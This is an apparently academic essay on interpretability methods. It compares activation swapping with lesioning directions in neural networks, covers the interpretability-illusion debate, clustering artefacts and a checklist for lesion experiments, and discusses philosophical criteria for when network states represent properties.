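Swapping in activations from another input can reveal a role that removal hides. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the results of swapping and removal depend on different quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions. In one of its examples, removing any single carrier of a signal moves the output only half as far as needed to change the answer, while swapping any one of them does change the answer. So if a swap changes the answer and a removal doesn't, the two results don't necessarily conflict.

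### Pathways that are normally inactive

Swapping also has a problem, which researchers still disagree about. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap can change a network's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their smallest example has three hidden units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*) for an input *x*, and output weights of 0, 2 and 1, so the output equals the input. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, and only unit 3 passes the signal on. Yet swapping along the diagonal between units 1 and 2 changes the output exactly as swapping unit 3 does, because the variation in unit 1 makes the swap change unit 2 as well.

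Makelov and colleagues extend this worry to interventions that subtract (*v* · *h*)*v* from an activation *h*, where *v* can have any length. If *v* has length 1, this is plain removal. Applied to their example, it gives these results:

| Direction removed | Activation left | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (*x*, 0, *x*) | *x* |
| Unit 1 | (0, 0, *x*) | *x* |
| Unit 2 | (*x*, 0, *x*) | *x* |
| Unit 3 | (*x*, 0, 0) | 0 |
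| Diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*) | 0 |
| Other diagonal (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (*x*/2, *x*/2, *x*) | 2*x* |

So the worry also applies here. Removing unit 1 or unit 2 has no effect, but removing the diagonal direction between them destroys the output. Someone who tested only that direction would conclude that it carries the signal.

A notional lesion is less likely to have this problem, because the direction it removes is computed from centroids. Unit 2 never varies, so every centroid has the same value on it as the grand mean, and the direction from the grand mean to a centroid has no component along that unit. If the direction were measured from zero instead, it would include units that are constantly active.

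Some spillover can remain even with the grand mean. Suppose a direction has a component of 0.8 on a unit the next layer doesn't use and 0.6 on one it does. If an input's activation on the unused unit is 1 higher than usual, the lesion subtracts an extra 0.48 from the unit the next layer uses.

To detect an inactive pathway, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into the part that later weights use and the part they ignore, and repeat the swap with the first part alone. They tried this in GPT-2 small, also on sentences with two names. They trained one direction in an MLP, a block of hidden units that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The figures show how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, and above 100% the preference reverses on average:

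| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction worked mostly because of its ignored part. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream and confirming any result with other evidence.

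Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks distribute information. They note that the MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases and interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. A second experiment, on factual knowledge, trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection about the 4.2%, arguing that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself if several components contribute to that answer.

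Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they swap the activation for *x* = 5 into the run for *x* = 1, using only the part of unit 3's direction that affects the output. The output is 1.8 instead of 5 because they leave that part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, gives 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the discrepancy larger. The diagonal also passes after rescaling, because a single output depends on only one direction. This example therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

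*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the table of removals, separately removing the two diagonals and unit 3 changes the output by −*x*, +*x* and −*x*, which add up to the −*x* from removing everything.

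Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. Methods that reward a larger effect find directions that exaggerate it. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They classify clustering and differences of means among the methods that ignore the effect when choosing a direction, so notional lesions that use these methods should be less prone to exaggeration. An experimenter who tries many clusters and keeps the one with the most striking errors loses this advantage.

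*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also chooses subspaces without regard to their effect. It looks for ones that depend on each other as little as possible, and argues that swapping one is then less likely to create an unnatural combination.

The most useful check on a notional lesion is to compare how much it changes the output scores with how much they change when every activation vector in the layer is replaced by the grand mean. If removing one direction changes the scores more than this replacement does, other directions must normally counteract it. A second check is to remove only the part of *u* that the next layer's weights use, rescaled to length 1, and see whether the errors persist.

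### Clusters that the method created

Clustering finds groups even in a continuous spread of activation vectors, so an experimenter may lesion a cluster that doesn't exist. Suppose the vectors follow a normal distribution along some direction. Splitting them at the mean gives two groups whose centroids are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the split accounts for 64% of the variance along that direction. These figures look like good evidence of two clusters, even though there is no gap between the groups.

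The errors after a lesion may look the same whether the network represents two real clusters or only a graded quantity such as size, with no category of "large" things. If the network gives one answer for values above the mean and another for values below it, removing the direction destroys that distinction in both cases.

One check is to plot *u* · *h* for held-out inputs and look for a gap. Another is to generate artificial vectors from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, then cluster them in the same way. If the clusters in the real vectors are no better separated than those in the artificial ones, there is little reason to think the real vectors form distinct groups.

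A gentler lesion tests whether the network uses the category or the graded value. The experimenter replaces each vector's component along *u* with the average for its cluster. This keeps the difference between clusters but removes the variation within them. If the network's answers and scores barely change, it needs only cluster membership from that direction. If it gets many inputs near the boundary wrong, or the scores change substantially, it also uses the graded value.

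### An ordered checklist

The order matters because an early failure can make the later steps pointless:

1. Choose the layer, clusters, direction and origin, and write down the expected errors before running the lesion.
2. Check the clusters on held-out inputs and against artificial vectors without clusters.
3. Keep the weights fixed, run the intact and lesioned networks on new inputs, and count the answers for each class.
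4. Compare the damage with that from at least 100 control lesions that remove the same variance.
5. Repeat the lesion with the best constant, and look for units that become active for the first time.
6. Train new linear and nonlinear classifiers to recover the target and other properties.
7. Repeat the lesion with only the part of the direction that the next layer uses, and compare its effect on the scores with removing the whole layer's variation.
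8. If few errors appear, hold later layers at their normal values and try a swap.
9. Repeat the procedure in several networks trained from different random weights.

Networks trained on the same task can differ widely in how well they withstand lesions, so each network needs its own controls. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, varying the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best were more robust to the removal of units than the five that generalised worst.

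A report also has to describe the lesion precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation in a language model, including the replacement value and the word positions affected. For a notional lesion, the minimum is:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Layer | Which layer, before or after the activation function, and which word positions in a language model |
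| Direction | How the experimenter found it, from which inputs, and whether the projection is orthogonal or oblique |
| Origin | Zero, the grand mean or another point, and any constant put in place of the removed component |
| Variance removed | The share of the layer's total variance |
| Controls | How many, how they were matched, and the full range of damage they caused |
| Errors | The confusion matrix before and after the lesion, on inputs not used to find the direction |
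| Networks | How many, how their training differed, and the result for each |

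## From an effect on behaviour to a claim about representation

Suppose an experimenter removes the direction for docility, the predicted errors appear, and the result passes every check. The removal then caused the errors. There are three conclusions one might draw from this:

- The network needs this state to do its task.
- The network uses the information about docility that the state carries.
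- The state represents docility.

Different results bear on each:

| Lesion result | Needs the state | Uses its information about docility | State represents docility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on inputs of every kind | Supported | No support | No support |
| Errors mainly on docile animals, with scattered wrong answers | Supported | Weak support | No support |
| Docile animals get exactly the answers of their non-docile matches | Supported | Supported | Some evidence |
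| No errors | Evidence against | Open | Open |

A network can depend on a hidden unit that carries no information. Suppose a network has separate output units for docile, hairy and pet, and one hidden unit that is always fully active and helps push the "docile" output over its threshold. If that output never reaches its threshold without the hidden unit, deleting the unit makes the network treat every docile animal like its non-docile match. But the unit's activation never varies, so it can't carry information about anything, and fixing it at its mean would change nothing. Matched errors therefore support a claim about use only if the lesion removed variation rather than a constant.

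A network can also use information in one part of a layer without needing that part, if another part carries a copy. So a lesion that causes no errors is evidence that the network doesn't need the lesioned part, but the network may still have been using it.

A network might also use information about a property without representing it, though it is harder to see how. Shea retells the story of a network that learned to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs without tanks, then failed badly on a new batch. All the tank photographs were from the morning and the others from the afternoon, and the network had learned the difference in light. The researchers never published the experiment, so it is best treated as an illustration. On the first batch, the network's internal state carried reliable information about tanks and the network used that state to answer, but few people would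 conclude that it represented tanks.

Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, claims that all sides agree that correlation alone is not enough for representation, although they disagree about what else is needed. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly argues that a system can share a lot of information with a variable without having a state that represents it, because a representation has to play a role in the system that depends on its content.

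### Units, clusters or the whole arrangement

We have to decide what counts as a state before we can ask what it represents. According to Shea, a vehicle of content should abstract from the details of particular weights, belong to the mechanism by which the network works, be shareable by other networks trained on the same task, and help to explain success on new inputs. He thinks clusters meet all four conditions and single units don't, so lesioning a unit is informative about content only where a cluster happens to line up with that unit.

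His later paper adds an example from the input layer of Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks. In one encoding, each colour sample consisted of 12 light readings on a scale from 0 to 255. Each reading was written as eight binary digits, and each digit went to its own input unit, for a total of 96. The fourth digit of a reading means little without the other seven, so Shea doubts that such a unit represents anything by itself. This is convincing for the later digits but less so for the first, which is 1 exactly when the reading is 128 or more. Deleting the unit for that first digit could cause many errors, but they would not show whether the unit represents "at least 128" or is only part of a numeral.

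Berkeley and Dawson interpret single units directly. According to Shea, Berkeley argued in 2000 that it is right in principle to look for what a unit's preferred inputs have in common, and others in this tradition plot each unit's activations to see whether they fall into groups. The best argument for the approach is that it sometimes works, as in the rule-and-exception network that Dawson studied with Medler and Kingstone, where most units had a simple interpretation and the lesion results were largely consistent with those interpretations. Shea replies that this is cluster analysis restricted to one unit at a time, which succeeds when the clusters lie along the units' axes.

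Dawson and Piercey found in 2001 that the same inputs can produce very similar activations on two or more hidden units. Someone who interprets single units would call two such units two copies of one representation, while Shea would call them one representation spread over two units. Lesion results can't distinguish these descriptions. If deleting either unit alone does nothing and deleting both causes errors, the result fits both descriptions equally well. The choice depends on which description also works for other networks and other inputs.

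O'Brien and Opie explain content by structural resemblance, in which relations among activation vectors mirror relations in the world. A network might represent orange, for example, partly because its activation for orange lies between those for red and yellow. Townsend compared this approach with clusters and with the flat-sided regions called polytopes. In a broad range of colour networks, the arrangement was consistent and matched human judgements of colour. In face networks, the relations between categories varied from one network to another and sometimes seemed artificial rather than reflecting how similar the faces look. This is a problem for resemblance as a general account of content, although a defender could reply that those networks represent some less familiar structure.

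A lesion that removes one cluster is a poor test of resemblance, because it can leave the distances among the other clusters unchanged. Replacing every activation vector with the centroid of its cluster would be a better test. On Shea's bold reading, where every point in a cluster is the same vehicle, the network's outputs should stay the same. If position within a cluster matters, the replacement should impair performance more on a shade between orange and yellow than on a typical orange. Shea allows for this result by accepting finer vehicles within a cluster whenever later layers use the differences between its points.

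In a later summary of his views, Shea allows either correlation or correspondence to connect a representation to the world, as long as internal processes exploit the connection to perform a task. On this view, clusters and resemblance no longer exclude each other, and experimenters can ask which relation each network exploits.

### Criteria that include intervention

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs to some task:

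- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She draws these from views that philosophers widely share, and offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than as a full definition. Millière and Buckner adopt the same three and point out that training a classifier on the activations tests only the first. Testing the others requires intervening on the network and showing that the resulting change in behaviour fits the hypothesis and that unfamiliar activations could not explain it.

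To test whether a network uses a piece of information, Harding applies an intervention she calls "ablate". It should remove the information in the form that later layers use, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. A notional lesion is meant to do the same, but one made by orthogonal projection also changes the rest of the activation when the removed direction overlaps with others.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. One could test this by changing the activation so that later layers process the word as a noun, and checking whether the classification improves. Harding's term for this kind of intervention is "correct". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes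 the opposite test, in which patching information from an input that has a property into one that lacks it should make the model more likely to misclassify the second input as having the property.

This explains why matched errors, unlike scattered errors, are evidence of representation. When the network treats a docile pet as if it were the same pet but not docile, the experimenter has made it misrepresent only that property. The reverse test is to add the docile direction to the activation for an animal that isn't docile. In the three-unit example, a hairy pet that isn't docile has the activation (−1, −1, 4). Adding *a* = (2, 2, 1) gives (1, 1, 5), the activation of a docile, hairy pet, and the network should answer as if the animal were docile.

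Millière and Buckner describe a two-way test that Ravfogel and colleagues ran on BERT in 2021. The model had to choose a singular or plural verb after a relative clause. Ravfogel and colleagues found directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them, then pushed the activation at the masked verb towards one side or the other. If BERT uses clause boundaries as grammar requires, marking the verb as inside the clause should raise the error rate, and marking it as outside should lower it. Testing both predictions is useful because general damage to the model could easily raise the error rate but is unlikely to lower it.

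Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs among the criteria. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the usual reason for including it, which is that a representation can be false, unlike information. The paper defines information as whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so information is always true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the criterion out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain behaviour, so a test for representation need not mention both. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for beliefs, calls Harding's criterion redundant for its purposes. The criterion is still worth keeping for lesion experiments because it gives the experimenter a specific error to predict.

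Evidence of misrepresentation doesn't establish that a system uses the information, however. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes information that a system could use from information it does use, and argues that misrepresentation is possible even when use hasn't been shown. If only information that a linear decoder can read counts as usable, even the best such decoder will make some mistakes, and one could call these misrepresentations. A classifier's errors on a layer's activations are of this kind, and they may be unrelated to the network's own errors.

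*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A state might then represent docility when the network sorts animals into pets and strays but not when it sorts them by species, and each claim about what the state represents would explain less. This is a weakness in a theory of representation, but it is harder for an experimenter to avoid, since a lesion experiment measures errors on one task and a network may use the same direction differently on another. Repeating the lesion across tasks is the obvious way to support a more general claim.

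An intervention can also reliably change a network's output without transferring the content associated with the activations. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports inserting activation patterns from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. The insertion shifted Phi-3's output towards the region associated with the original input, compared with a negative control. But when Phi-3 generated text freely, the content of that text diverged from the source's. The paper therefore claims to have transferred a vehicle and makes no claim about content. The same caution applies within one network. If intervening on a direction reliably changes the answers, that direction is a candidate vehicle, but we still need the pattern of errors to infer what it represents.

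### Are clusters idle?

A critic could accept all this and still deny that clusters affect the network's answers. Each unit's activation passes through its weights to the next layer, and someone who knew all of those steps could predict every answer without mentioning clusters. The clusters might then be a convenient description of activity that the units cause.

Shea replies that the same worry arises whenever two levels of description apply to one system, as with biology and physics, thoughts and brain processes, or a computer's 0s and 1s and its voltages. If the objection defeated clusters, it would defeat these too. He adds that clustering is a property of the whole network. The units and weights fully determine it, and the training inputs pick out which of the network's many properties count as its clusters.

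This shows that clusters are no worse off than other higher-level descriptions, but some higher-level descriptions are idle. The critic is right that the two clusters are idle in the invented network with output weights of 0.4 and −0.7, because the network's output doesn't distinguish them. Shea needs some way to tell idle clusters from ones that make a difference.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, provide one. They ask when a simple model *H* correctly describes the causal structure of a detailed system *L*, such as a network. Let *i* be an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) the corresponding intervention on the simple model, and τ a translation from states of the network into states of the model. The description is faithful if

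τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

for every intervention that the translation covers. In other words, one can intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the simple model, and the result is the same.

For the invented network with output weights of 2 and 1, the simple model is that the network answers "yes" for the first cluster and "no" for the second. If so, replacing A's activation with B's should leave the answer at "yes", and replacing it with C's should change it to "no", which is what happens. With output weights of 0.4 and −0.7, replacing one centroid with the other doesn't change the answer, so a model in which the cluster determines the answer fails.

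The translation may be undefined for some activations, including some that lesions produce. If a lesioned vector falls in no cluster, the cluster-level model makes no prediction about it, so an error there is not evidence for or against the model. Swapping activations between real inputs avoids this problem. So does a notional lesion that moves every vector into another existing cluster, as Shea's prediction about compound clusters requires.

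More than one description can pass the test. Geiger and colleagues consider a circuit that checks whether *x*₁ matches *x*₂, whether *x*₃ matches *x*₄, and then whether the two checks agree. A different model stores the result of the first check and whether the checks agree. Those two values determine the result of the second check, so each model translates exactly into the other. Someone could therefore claim that the system represents either "the second pair matches" or "the checks agree". Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules for translation allow too many claims about representation, and suggest judging such descriptions by how well they support generalisation and prediction. Shea's case for clusters relies on the same criterion.

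### Docile or quiet?

Suppose every docile animal in the sample is also quiet, and every other animal is loud. Removing the cluster would produce the same errors whether it represents docility or quietness, and even perfect matched errors wouldn't help, because each matched animal differs in both respects. New animals that have only one of the two properties can separate them:

| New animal | If the cluster tracks docility | If the cluster tracks quietness |
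|---|---|---|
| Docile but loud | It falls in the cluster, and the lesion changes its answer. | It falls outside, and the lesion changes nothing. |
| Quiet but not docile | It falls outside, and the lesion changes nothing. | It falls in the cluster, and the lesion changes its answer. |

The second batch of tank photographs served this purpose by separating tanks from morning light. Testing the intact network on new samples shows what it responds to, and a lesion shows whether those responses depended on this cluster. If both kinds of new animal fall in the cluster, neither label is right. Shea's rule excludes a disjunction such as "docile or quiet", so the experimenter should look for a broader property that both kinds share, perhaps calmness.

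New samples show what the cluster responds to, but not always what it represents. Suppose some quiet but vicious dogs fall in the cluster. One researcher might conclude that the cluster represents quietness and so classifies these dogs correctly, while another says it represents docility and misclassifies them. Both agree on every answer the network gives, before and after the lesion, so they need a standard of correctness that doesn't come from those answers.

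In a network that someone trained, the agreed meanings of the output units supply part of that standard. They may not be enough, because being quiet could well be relevant to being docile. Shea's procedure makes the problem worse by using only correctly classified inputs to determine a cluster's content. If the network classifies the vicious dogs as docile, the procedure discards those cases, so they can't count against "docile" as the cluster's content. His treatment of the tank network suggests that he would take such failures as evidence that the network had learned the wrong property, so it would be more consistent to include them when assigning content.

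Some candidates for what a state represents are harder still to separate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites Fodor's point that a dog causes a brain state through reflected light and an image on the retina, so causation alone doesn't explain why the state should represent the dog and not the light. An experimenter can change the lighting to rule out any one pattern of light, but can hardly rule out "whatever patterns dogs produce". The paper concludes that content also depends on how later systems use the state. Lesions are good evidence of such use, but a system that acts on "dog" will usually behave the same way as one that acts on "a pattern that dogs produce".

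The candidate contents can also differ in kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) follows Chalmers in warning that talk of "features" obscures whether a network represents objects, properties or relations. Shea assigns each cluster a complete content, such as "this input is docile", without separate parts for the input and docility. Errors on one animal at a time don't show whether the network represents this or has a concept of docility that it could apply to an animal it isn't currently processing. Showing that it has such a concept would require finding the same state combined with states that stand for different individuals.

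On Shea's account, content also depends partly on how a network developed. A second network could have exactly the same weights by chance, without any training. Every lesion would produce the same errors in both, yet the account gives a reason to assign content only to the trained one. Critics cite such cases against theories that tie content to history, because the two networks work identically. If Shea is right, lesion results cannot determine content without facts about training. Those facts are easier to obtain for an artificial network than for a brain, because the network's builders chose the training examples and the correct answers.
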